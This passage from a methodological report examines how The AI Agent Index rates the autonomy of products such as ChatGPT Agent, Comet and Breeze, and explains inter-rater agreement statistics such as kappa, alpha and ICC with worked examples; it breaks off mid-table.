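| Enterprise, during design | L1 to L2 | Eight platforms offer AI help with design |
| Enterprise, once deployed | L3 to L5 | Six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n |

The chat range, levels 1 to 3, describes assistants that carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. It does not fit Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which also count as chat products but reach level 4. The home page of *The AI Agent Index* omits this qualification and applies the range to "chat agents" in general.

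Even for a turn-based assistant, the rating depends on the mode. Staufer and colleagues put regular chat at L1 and "deep research", in which the assistant searches at length and writes a report, at L3 to L5. ChatGPT has such a mode, which they used to look for candidates. A reader could therefore rate ChatGPT L1 to L2 from its own entry, L1 to L3 from the summary for its type, or as high as L5 from the remark about deep research.

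For browser agents, the evidence for L4 is better than for L5. Staufer and colleagues count Comet and Browser Use among the five browser agents and write that neither gives people a way to get involved while a task is running. But the Index's website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product, which leaves Comet as the only example from the browser group. Two of the other four, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, offer a "watch mode" in which the user oversees critical actions live. Staufer and colleagues also report that browser agents ask for approval before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, which is characteristic of L4.

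The two enterprise ratings describe different activities. The L1 to L2 rating covers design, when an employee arranges triggers, actions and safeguards on a visual canvas, sometimes with help from an AI assistant. The higher rating covers the finished agent, which can be set off by a new email or a database change and may complete the task with nobody involved. The low rating mostly reflects how much control people have while building an agent, and the high one reflects how little they may have once it is running. The website's summary that enterprise agents "move from" one range to the other could be misread as saying that a single agent gains autonomy.

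These differences between types of product are plausible, but they result partly from the method. The coders sorted products by interface and then rated them on a scale that depends on the user's role, much of which is visible in the interface. The interface therefore nearly rules out some ratings, such as L5 for a chat assistant that returns control after every reply, or L1 for a workflow that starts automatically.

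The website also reports that autonomy levels are "rising in parallel" with the number of releases. The two editions cannot establish this because the first has no autonomy levels. The 2025 edition rates each product at a single date, so it cannot show whether any of them became more autonomous. Newer types of product may well be more autonomous than older ones, which would raise the market average. Testing that would require rating earlier versions with the same instructions. The website counts 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy" but does not define the phrase there, so a later team could not reliably repeat the count.

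### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to carry out tasks on websites, such as booking appointments. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates it L2 to L4. The coder assigned L2 because users can take over the browser and hand control back, and the agent can also assign control to the user. The coder assigned L3 because the agent can ask for feedback, and L4 because it sometimes carries on if the user does not reply.

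During one task with the same settings, the user might log in to a website, answer a question about dates, ignore the next question and return to find the work nearly finished. The agent needs the user's input before completing a purchase, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page describes a watch mode that requires supervision on certain sites. Staufer and colleagues point out that users of the wider chat interface may not know when a request will lead to real actions, because the same window also handles ordinary questions at L1.

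Comet has a range of L4 to L5 for a different reason. In the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the coder observed that users have little chance to take over or give feedback and that the agent did not seem to pause for them, which rules out L2 and L3. The choice between L4 and L5 depends on whether Comet ever asks for approval. The coder had not seen it do so and wrote "Unclear if L4 or L5". One request to confirm a payment would have shown L4 behaviour, but any number of tasks without a request could not fully establish L5, because the next task might produce one.

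The paper omits that doubt and states that Comet "operates at L4-L5 autonomy" and proceeds without approval once started. A reader of the paper alone could reasonably assume that Comet sometimes works at L4 and sometimes at L5. The entry is also inconsistent about approvals. The coder entered "Not applicable" for approval requirements, an answer the instructions reserve for questions irrelevant to a product. "UNSURE" would have matched the explanation of the rating better.

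Breeze is rated L1 to L3 during design and L5 once deployed. This follows the enterprise pattern, although Staufer and colleagues report a design range of only L1 to L2 for such platforms generally. Customers build agents by filling in parts of a prompt template, so they need no programming skills. If a customer keeps HubSpot's default approvals, the agent may be closer to L4 than to L5.

Breeze also shows why readers need to know an agent's action scope as well as its autonomy. It works mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits its effects on the outside world. Breeze may have a higher autonomy level than Comet, which works on other people's sites on the open web, and still have fewer ways to affect strangers. It could, however, seriously damage the customer's own records. Staufer and colleagues also list Breeze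 among four products that run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them, so its user may lack even the off-switch that L5 allows.

The rule about the most capable agent also leaves room for judgment in the AI Agent Index's entry for *Agent Builder*, OpenAI's visual tool for building workflows. The coder rated the design work L1 and wrote that the resulting agents "seem to be around L4", because the user's main role is to approve or reject actions. Builders can include a step for human approval, and OpenAI's safety guidance recommends keeping approvals on. An agent built without them would presumably be closer to L5. The coder seems to have rated Agent Builder as OpenAI recommends using it, whereas the L5 rating for Breeze describes a setup that departs from HubSpot's default.

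Both ratings are defensible, because the most capable agent is not necessarily the least supervised one. But part of the apparent difference between the two platforms may come from the coders' choice of configuration, so a company choosing between them cannot conclude from the ratings that Agent Builder keeps people more closely involved.

### What a range adds

Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent have the same highest level in the Index, L4, as agents made with Agent Builder. Their ranges show that Claude Code can also work as little more than a chatbot, and that ChatGPT Agent lets its user take over. The lower end of a range is often more useful to a company that wants to restrict an agent, because it may indicate how much control users can keep. The upper end matters more to someone worried about what an employee could switch on.

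Averaging the two ends of a product's range would be worse than using either one. The midpoint for Claude Code is 2.5, which describes neither plan mode nor auto-approve. The midpoint for ChatGPT Agent is 3, which would imply an agent that consults its user and would leave out both the takeover button and the times when the agent continues without an answer. A researcher comparing products statistically should therefore keep both ends of the range, or choose one and say which.

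A range still doesn't show how often a product works at each level. ChatGPT Agent would be L2 to L4 whether its users took over in half of all tasks or in one of a thousand. Nor does a range show why it was given. For Claude Code it reflects a choice of settings, for ChatGPT Agent mixed behaviour within a task, and for Comet the coder's uncertainty. An administrator may be able to lower Claude Code's level by turning off auto-approve, but changing a setting would not resolve the uncertainty about Comet. The explanations are on the website, and anyone who copies only the levels into a spreadsheet will lose them.

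### Changes since December 2025

The 2025 edition was still the latest in late August 2026, when the AI Agent Index's *2025 Edition* page listed the same 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections through an online form, but the ratings still describe the products as they were at the end of 2025. OpenAI has since announced the closure of two of the products and may have replaced a third.

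Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI planned to close Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than a year after its launch, and move its agentic browsing into a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages now include instructions for removing Atlas after its retirement. The Atlas rating does not automatically carry over to the desktop app because, although the underlying technology may be similar, a coder would need to reassess when the app asks for approval and how users can intervene.

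OpenAI also decided to withdraw Agent Builder, announcing in a June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) that the tool would be unavailable from 30 November. It recommended that customers move their workflows to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers, or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT. The Agents SDK was among the Index's 95 candidates but not its 30 rated products, and the entry criteria exclude development frameworks. Some agents that customers built with a rated product may therefore move to software that the Index does not cover.

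ChatGPT Agent's position is less certain. Its weekly paying users fell from four million at launch to under one million within months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which cites The Information. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, users wrote that agent mode had vanished and that a product called ChatGPT Work seemed to be replacing it. One user found that Work could open LinkedIn but could not let them take over the browser to log in.

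These are individual accounts, not an OpenAI announcement. If they are accurate, the replacement lacks the takeover button that justified the L2 end of ChatGPT Agent's range. Losing the button would raise the lowest level at which people could use the product, even though the product could do less. A company that had approved ChatGPT Agent because users could take control would need to review that decision.

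Staufer and colleagues archived the web sources they linked, so readers can still check much of what OpenAI published about the products it decided to withdraw. It is harder to check how those products behaved. The coder made the estimate that Agent Builder's agents were "around L4" without a planned trial, and OpenAI's closing date of 30 November 2026 left limited time for anyone to test it.

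## How is agreement between coders measured, and what can the numbers hide?

A second coder can rate even a withdrawn product from archived documents, and the team can compare the two ratings. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of products to which both coders gave the same level. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because most products are at the same level. If 18 of 20 products are plainly L4, a coder who rates every product L4 without reading anything will agree with a careful coder on 90% of them.

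Researchers therefore also report coefficients that correct for chance. The best known, for two coders, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pe, a researcher multiplies the two coders' shares of products placed at each level, then adds the results across all levels. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

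*Measurement in Health and Disease* gives data from 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who were asked twice, on a questionnaire and in an interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. The two answers matched for 86 children, or 91.5%. Because most children answered yes, random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 57% of the time. Agreement was therefore about 34 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 43, which gives a kappa of 0.80.

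### Choosing a coefficient

Under Cohen's kappa, a disagreement between L4 and L5 counts as much as one between L1 and L5. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two levels. With quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of the distance, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

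Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more coders. Each product's score is the share of coder pairs that agree on its level. If three of four coders choose L4 and the other chooses L3, three of the six pairs agree, so the product scores 0.5. The researcher averages these scores across products, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, based on how often the coders as a group used each level. Different people may rate different products, but every product needs the same number of ratings.

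Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two levels. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) sets out the version for ordered levels, in which the distance depends on how many ratings lie between the two levels. A disagreement that skips a level coders often use therefore counts for more than one that skips a level they rarely use.

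The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between products rather than from differences between coders or random error. It can be calculated for a single coder's ratings or for the average of several coders' ratings, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's average. If an index publishes one coder's level for each product, the single-coder figure is the relevant one.

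James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, give broadly similar advice on which coefficient to use.

| Ratings | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two coders rate every product, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two coders rate every product, ordered levels | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more coders, same number per product, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
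| Three or more coders, ordered levels | Ordinal alpha |
| Some ratings missing, or a varying number of coders | Alpha |
| Numerical scores | ICC, or alpha with numerical distances |

Many researchers report none of these measures. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, chosen to illustrate different practices, and classed 26 as reporting no agreement measure. Another 5 gave only raw agreement, and 11 used a coefficient that did not fit their design. A few had no ratings of their own to check.

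### A worked example

Suppose that two coders, A and B, sort 20 invented products into low, middle and high agency.

| | B: low | B: middle | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A: middle | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| A: high | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 7 | 20 |

The coders agree on the 13 products along the diagonal, so raw agreement is 13/20, or 0.65. Chance agreement is (5×4 + 8×9 + 7×7)/400, or 0.3525. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.3525)/(1 − 0.3525), or about 0.46.

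Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each one-step disagreement as 1 point and each two-step disagreement as 4. All seven disagreements are one step apart, so they total 7 points. Chance would produce 9.8 one-step and 3.15 two-step disagreements on average, which total 22.4 points. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 7/22.4, or about 0.69.

Kappa is lower than raw agreement because it corrects for the matches expected by chance. Weighted kappa is higher than kappa because neither coder called a product low when the other called it high. If another pair of coders produced a table with the rows (3, 0, 3), (0, 5, 0) and (4, 0, 5), their raw agreement would also be 0.65 and their kappa 0.46. But their weighted kappa would be only 0.06, because all their disagreements would be between low and high.

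Raw agreement is suitable for readers who want to know how often the other coder would have given a product a different rating from the published one. Unweighted kappa is suitable when each level has its own rules, because any mismatch would put a product under the wrong rules. Weighted kappa is better for ranking products or following a market over time, when a small error does little harm.

Quadratic weights can understate a disagreement that matters. L4 and L5 are one step apart, for example, but only L4 lets the user approve or reject actions. A company whose policy depends on one boundary should calculate agreement at that boundary. In the worked example, a company that bans only high-agency products would find that the coders agree on 16 of 20 decisions, with a kappa of 0.56.

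For the same table, ordinal alpha is 0.69, the ICC for a single coder is 0.70, and the ICC for the average of both coders is 0.82. A team that chose its coefficient after seeing the results could report a value as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.82, so teams should choose the coefficient beforehand and publish the full table.

### When one answer is rare

Agreement scores that correct for chance can be very low when nearly every item gets the same answer. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked 37 professional raters to look for human-like behaviours in 924 exchanges with chatbots, with three raters judging each exchange. For one behaviour, explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user, raters agreed on 95.57% of items, yet alpha was 0.101.

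If that percentage is an average over pairs of raters, the two figures imply that only about 2.5% of the answers were "yes". Chance alone would then produce about 95.1% agreement, and the raters did only half a percentage point better. The figures also imply that nearly all the agreement was on exchanges where neither rater saw the behaviour, and that when one rater did see it, another saw it only about one time in eight.

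Empathy had almost the same alpha, 0.111, but raw agreement of only 55.57%. The answers must have been close to evenly split, so rarity cannot explain the low alpha. The raters disagreed about what counted as empathy. For claims to a personal history, such as childhood memories, agreement was 87.45% and alpha was 0.616. Raw agreement was lower than for friendship and romance, but the higher alpha is much better evidence that raters could recognise the behaviour.

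Some researchers use another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare answers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. The two differ because they define chance agreement differently. With answers in those proportions, it is about 79% under kappa's formula and about 21% under AC1's. But a high AC1 can still hide disagreement about rare answers. For the references to friendship and romance, AC1 would be about 0.95, even though raters rarely agreed on a positive case.

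The same problem could affect a yes-or-no question about action scope, such as whether an agent can spend money without approval. If few agents can, a team should report how often a second coder confirmed a "yes", along with raw agreement and alpha.

### Ratings given as ranges

The AI Agent Index rates many products with a range of levels, which standard coefficients do not handle directly. Counting only exact matches would be too strict, because it would treat L1–L4 and L2–L4 as a complete disagreement. One alternative is to compare the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Another is to treat each rating as a set of levels and measure the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which James describes for comparing passages that annotators mark in a text. For ratings, it is twice the number of shared levels divided by the sum of the number of levels in each range.

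| Coder A | Coder B | Lower ends | Upper ends | Dice overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1–L4 | L2–L4 | 1 apart | Same | 0.86 |
| L4–L5 | L4 | Same | 1 apart | 0.67 |
| L1–L5 | L3 | 2 apart | 2 apart | 0.33 |
| L1–L2 | L3–L4 | 2 apart | 2 apart | 0 |

The last two rows have the same differences at both ends, but the ranges overlap in only one of them. Overlap doesn't measure how far apart two ranges are when they share no levels. L1–L2 has no overlap with either L3–L4 or L4–L5, although it is closer to L3–L4. Vague coders can also score well, since someone who wrote L1–L5 for every product would score 0.75 against every range of three levels.

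For most purposes, it is better to report an ordinal alpha or weighted kappa for each end, because these coefficients correct for chance and the two ends have different uses. The overlap is a useful supplement.

None of these figures shows why a coder gave a range. If one coder writes L4 and another writes L4–L5 because the documents are unclear, they may have read the evidence the same way and differ only in how they record doubt. Coders could avoid this ambiguity by rating each configuration separately and recording their confidence in another field. That would produce more ratings, but ratings of the same product are not independent evidence about the rubric.

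### Ten to thirty products

Samples of ten to thirty products leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that two coders agree on 5 of 10 systems. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, has a simple form when the observed share is one half:

0.5 ± 1.96 / (2√(n + 1.96²))

If coders agree on 5 of 10 systems, the margin of error is 1.96/(2 × 3.72), or 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 76%. On a larger set of similar systems, the coders could usually disagree, or they could agree on three-quarters of them. Agreement on 15 of 30 systems still gives an interval of 33% to 67%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points on either side would take more than 90 systems.

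In the worked example, the interval for raw agreement is 43% to 82%. A simple approximation gives an interval of about 0.14 to 0.78 for kappa, but it is unreliable with only 20 products.

These calculations treat the products as a random sample, which they rarely are. The Index includes several OpenAI products with similar documentation, so a coder who misreads one may misread the others in the same way. Such repeated errors make the real uncertainty greater than the formula gives. Even a team that has rated every product it cares about needs an interval to predict agreement on next year's products.

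The choice of coders also adds uncertainty. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* tests this by leaving out each annotator in turn and recalculating alpha. Alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single annotator was responsible for the result. This check is impossible with only two coders, and one coder's unusual reading of the rubric can determine the whole figure.

### Indexes that admit only highly agentic products

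Coefficients also depend on how much the products differ. The ICC is the variance between products divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the variance between products is 1.5 and the error variance is 0.5, the ICC is 0.75. If an index includes only similar products and the variance between them falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the coders' errors are the same size.

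Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed this with real grant reviews. An earlier study of 25 proposals, all funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had found a reliability of zero, and other writers cited it as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality and 72 from another organisation. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 and 0.37 in the two sets, and that of an average of three reviewers was 0.61 and 0.64. When they included less than about the top 70% of proposals, the single-reviewer estimates fell to zero.

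When each item has only two or three reviewers, common statistical methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero even if the true reliability is higher. A reported zero from a small study of agents would therefore be weak evidence that the coders were guessing.

The 2025 Index required at least L2 autonomy, which excluded many simple tools that coders would probably have found easy to rate. This narrower range is likely to have lowered measured reliability less than it did for the grant proposals. Erosheva and colleagues narrowed the range severely by selecting the best proposals using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, while the Index still contains ratings from L1 to L5. The effect also varies in other fields. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* attributes a 13% reduction in reliability to narrowed spread for one kind of research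 rating, about 2% for another, and practically none for ratings that employers collected for administrative purposes.

A team could widen the spread of ratings by adding products with very little agency. That would be reasonable if the rubric is meant for the whole market, but it could also make a poor rubric look good, since almost any coder can tell a calculator from a browser agent. The sample should resemble the products that people will use the ratings to choose between. A company choosing among browser agents, which the Index mostly places at L4 to L5, needs to know whether coders can tell those agents apart, and a low coefficient within that group would be a warning.

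### What counts as good enough

Three sets of thresholds are in use or under discussion. Caban cites Krippendorff's and proposes another for evaluations of AI agents.

| Proposed by | Value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| | 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| | 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| | 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | 0.667 | Minimum for tentative conclusions |
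| | 0.80 | Minimum for reliable conclusions |
| Caban | 0.67 | Minimum for exploratory work |
| | 0.70 | Minimum for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk |
| | 0.80 | Minimum for decisions on deployment, compliance or regulatory reporting |

The first set of labels comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which introduced it while discussing how two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. The paper calls the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In the worked example, the coders' agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by weighted kappa, so the label depends on the choice of coefficient.

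Caban argues that the Landis and Koch scale has no special authority for AI. His strictest threshold, an alpha of at least 0.80, is the same as Krippendorff's, but he makes it a condition for using the scores in a high-stakes decision. An agency rating that determines whether a company may deploy an agent would need to meet it. There is little evidence for these exact numbers. Caban describes a similar minimum of 0.70, for comparing simulated with real users, as a round-number convention.

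Caban's own survey shows how hard the standard is to meet. He coded the 55 papers himself, and three language models from different companies coded them independently. Alpha was 0.834 for identifying which coefficient each paper reported, but only 0.536 for judging whether that coefficient suited the design. His headline figure, that about 80% of the papers used unsuitable, incomplete or no agreement statistics, comes from that judgment. Because its alpha is below his lowest threshold, he gives a range of 61% to 84% across the four coders. A rubric for agency also mixes facts stated in the sources with judgments, so one coefficient for all its fields could hide poor agreement on the fields that matter most.

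The main objection to fixed cut-offs is that a coefficient depends partly on which products are sampled. Equally careful coders can meet a cut-off with one set of products and miss it with another because the second set contains a rare category or varies less. The problem is worse in small studies. The ordinal alpha of 0.69 in the worked example passes at 0.667 and fails at 0.70, but 20 products are too few to support so fine a distinction.

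*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education, proposes using agreement as a diagnostic instead of a pass mark. Low agreement may show that a definition needs work or that coders need training.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated AI systems' responses. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks rather than carelessness. Averaging the three scores would not have helped much, since the ICC was 0.087 for one psychiatrist and only 0.223 for the average. Caban responds that the right course in such a case is to define the concept better rather than lower the threshold.

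These positions are compatible, since a low coefficient is a good reason not to base a decision on the ratings, and the pattern of disagreements helps explain what went wrong. A minimum value is most defensible when a team sets it before coding and applies it to the lower end of the confidence interval, although few studies of 20 products would then meet it. Ideally, the minimum would also depend on how serious mistakes would be. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) relates inter-rater reliability to the lowest false positive rate that a selection process can achieve. For AI agents, a false positive might be an agent that a company approves because a coder rated its autonomy too low.

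### Independent coding and review

All these coefficients assume that coders work without seeing each other's answers. Caban gives an example in WebArena Verified, a corrected version of a set of test tasks for web agents. A second annotator labelled every task without seeing the first annotator's labels, and kappa was 0.83 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.85). The labels concerned the quality of the tasks, so this does not show that people agree equally well about agents.

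The AI Agent Index had reviewers check existing answers, so its 37 discrepancies in 1,350 fields don't show 97% agreement between independent coders. A reviewer who would have chosen L3 may accept an L4 rating as defensible without recording a disagreement. The fields also include many simple facts, such as prices, so the overall discrepancy rate is weak evidence of agreement on the 30 autonomy ratings.

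Review is still worth doing because it catches errors. A team can measure agreement and also review the ratings by having coders work independently, then calculating the coefficient before they discuss their differences. The coefficient describes the ratings before discussion, so the published ratings will probably be better than it suggests. The team should keep the original ratings so that others can see what changed.

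Independence also applies to the search for evidence. Caban gave his language models the full text of each paper, so finding the relevant passage was part of the task. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models offered as evidence did not appear in the paper. If a second coder of an AI product receives the first coder's links, the comparison tests how the two interpret the same pages, but not whether the second coder would have found those pages.

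Running the same language model twice measures its consistency with itself, not agreement between coders. Caban's models, for example, repeated their own answers 95% to 100% of the time when asked which coefficient a paper reported. People who have trained together can have a milder version of the same problem. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share biases. The coders of the 2025 Index had refined their instructions together, so even blind coding within that group might overstate how well outsiders would agree using only the written rubric.

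## How consistently do independent coders apply the rubrics?

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of source code, in which Cihon and colleagues had three researchers score ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They chose the five projects depending on AutoGen that had the most GitHub stars, and five others they considered significant, such as AutoGen Studio. The coders gave each application a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on five attributes.

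| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | The developer fixes how agents interact | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit on interaction | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A Docker container, which shields the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
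| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Pre-configured tools for specific actions | Code execution | 0.30 |

Pooled across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. The five separate kappas average only 0.54. The difference probably comes from pooling. In the final consensus scores, eight of the ten applications are at the top level for actions and none is at the top level for observability. A coder who knew only that these applications usually run code and keep logs could match a colleague fairly often, and many of those matches would count as agreement beyond chance in a pooled kappa. The separate kappas are therefore a better guide to whether coders could tell one application from another.

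### Why actions had the lowest kappa

The rubric for actions contrasts pre-configured tools for specific actions with code execution that "permits arbitrary actions". One tool can fit both descriptions. For example, a developer-added tool that runs any script the model writes is pre-configured but allows arbitrary actions. Cihon and colleagues give the related explanation that code is harder to review when an application's abilities come from custom tools or additional frameworks as well as from AutoGen.

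The signs that coders looked for in the code pose the same problem. An application belonged at the higher level unless its developer had switched off AutoGen's own code execution. If that was off, the application belonged at the lower level, or at the middle level if the model's instructions contained the phrase "execute the function". An application could therefore look like a simple chatbot if it ran code through another framework, or if its developer had described a search tool in different words. A coder who followed these signs could reach a different score from one who followed the definitions.

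Coders had less to interpret when rating orchestration and human involvement, because AutoGen's settings match those questions much more closely. For orchestration, they looked for a limit on the number of rounds or automatic replies. For human involvement, they looked at AutoGen's human-input setting, whose three values correspond to the three levels.

The low kappa for actions also reflects how similar the applications' scores were on that attribute. If, on both actions and orchestration, the coders were unanimous about seven applications and one coder dissented on each of the other three, pairs of coders would agree 80% of the time on each attribute. With the majority score taken as the consensus, this pattern can produce the published kappas of 0.30 for actions and 0.67 for orchestration. The kappas differ because chance agreement would be about 71% for actions, where most applications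 are at the top level, but only about 40% for orchestration, where the scores are more spread out.

Other patterns also fit the kappas and consensus scores, so the coders may really have disagreed more often about actions, but these figures are not enough to establish it. There is better evidence that observability was hard to rate. Its consensus scores are split evenly between two levels, so one dominant answer cannot explain the kappa of 0.47. Cihon and colleagues report that coders struggled to separate logs that help a developer from information that makes a user meaningfully aware of what the agent is doing.

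They had a similar problem with the environment, because an application in a restricted setting may still reach other systems through an API, which lets programs exchange requests. By default, a Docker container protects the host machine but allows internet access.

Human involvement had one of the highest kappas, yet two of its consensus scores are difficult to explain. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team, a software development application, and GraphRAG, which reasons over data, as having one sub-agent that requires a human and others that carry out the work without requiring one. The coding guide puts such mixed settings at the middle level, but the consensus scores put GraphRAG at the lower level and Dream Team at the higher one. The person's role may have differed between the two, since Cihon and colleagues mention "a fallback or main input", but the rubric has no rule for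 that difference.

### Research agents

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do parts of scientific research, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and writing papers. One coder read 26 works in full, 24 of which described runnable systems, and recorded seven properties of each. A second coder, who had not seen the first coder's ratings, then rated a random sample of ten systems on the four properties that Ding and colleagues considered most subjective.

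| Property | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| Materials released, such as code, prompts and records of runs | 90% |
| Method of checking whether results are new | 60% |
| Disclosure of how many attempts were made and how results were selected | 60% |
| Autonomy level | 50% |

The autonomy scale differs from the L1 to L5 scale in the AI Agent Index. At level 0 a system only assists. At level 1 it can search and write code while a person directs the work. A level 2 system completes one stage of research alone, and a level 3 system links several stages. At level 4 the results feed into the next step, such as the choice of the next experiment. Level 5 is open-ended research, which Ding and colleagues treat as an aspiration and leave out of their map of current systems.

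A coder must consider who chooses the problem, who judges the evidence, whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step, whether it revises its hypotheses, and how much its developers disclose. A system can score highly on some of these and poorly on others, so coders may disagree when they combine them into a single level.

Chance could account for much of the agreement on five systems out of ten. Ding and colleagues place the systems they map at levels 2, 3 and 4. If both coders used those three levels in the same proportions, they would agree at least a third of the time by chance, and kappa could not exceed 0.25.

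The disagreement may come more from what the coders read than from the rubric. The first coder read full papers and the second read only abstracts. To identify level 4, a coder needs to know whether results determine the next step, and an abstract may omit this. ChatBattery, for example, ends with a laboratory synthesis. Ding and colleagues rate it level 3 because the synthesis confirms a final candidate and does not guide each round of the search. A coder who knew only about the laboratory test could reasonably choose level 4.

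Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison measures how repeatable the labels are, not whether the first coder was right, and they leave a second full-text coding for future work. The repeatability result is also hard to interpret because the coders worked from different evidence. They might have agreed more often if both had read the full papers.

The 90% agreement on released materials is also puzzling. Ding and colleagues write that abstracts rarely mention released code, prompts or records of runs, so the second coder should have had little to work from. The coders may have agreed because most systems have the same answer. Of the 24 runnable systems, 83% release code, so a coder who assumed that code was available would usually have been right about that part of the entry.

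With ten systems, the gap between 90% and 50% amounts to four systems. Even if those four account for the whole difference, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance. It is reasonable to suspect that autonomy is harder to rate than released materials, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

Ding and colleagues responded by treating autonomy as a coarse label for organising the survey and putting more weight on whether released code supports what a system's developers claim. This is a sensible use of an uncertain rating, but one of their main results still depends on that rating. They place nine systems at level 4 and find that only one of them lets an outside check, in this case a physical measurement, determine its next step. Another coder might have placed six or twelve systems at that level.

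### The 37 discrepancies in the AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index has a much larger set of checked entries, but the 37 discrepancies that Staufer and colleagues report among 1,350 fields came from a review, not from independent coding. The total also doesn't show how often reviewers disputed the autonomy ratings. The Index has 30 of these, one for each product, so the 37 discrepancies could include all of them or none. Both extremes are unlikely, but the total would be the same whether reviewers disputed one autonomy rating or fifteen.

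Coders found no information for 227 of the fields, so a reviewer only had to confirm that none was available. The other entries average 14 words, and two people can describe the same feature in different words without disagreeing. The number of discrepancies therefore depends partly on how large a difference a reviewer thought worth raising.

An agreement coefficient for the autonomy field would be much more informative than the pooled count, but the paper's description of its method reports only the count. Dividing the work by field did not produce a second set of autonomy levels to compare with the first.

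Agreement figures seem to be rare for other ratings of agents too. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) reviewed schemes that grade the maturity, readiness or governance of agents and the organisations that use them. They found no reported figures for how far assessors agreed on the levels of any scheme they examined. They ran 600 logged queries in October 2026, but they note that their collection of papers is not exhaustive.

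### Three language models and thirty repositories

Having several people rate every product takes time, and language models could do some of the work. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI-assisted grading to extend their method to all open-source AutoGen applications. Naik and colleagues have tried something similar with a different rating scale, which awards an agent zero to seven "stripes" for engineering maturity, meaning how well its developers have shown that it is reliable, safe and observable.

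The study rates maturity rather than agency, and higher maturity may even go with lower agency. An agent can gain credit for waiting for a person's approval before consequential actions, which would usually lower its autonomy level. The study is still relevant because rating agency involves many similar judgments. The judges must decide from code and documentation whether a person can stop an agent, whether it needs approval, and what limits apply to its actions.

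Three Claude Sonnet models rated 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 for each of 30 public repositories. They worked from a dossier of extracts limited to 90,000 characters and had to abstain if the relevant file might be missing. Fixed rules then converted the ratings into stripes. Agreement between the models, measured by alpha, was 0.854 across all capabilities (95% interval 0.828 to 0.877), but it varied widely from one capability to another.

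| Capability | What the judges had to establish | Alpha |
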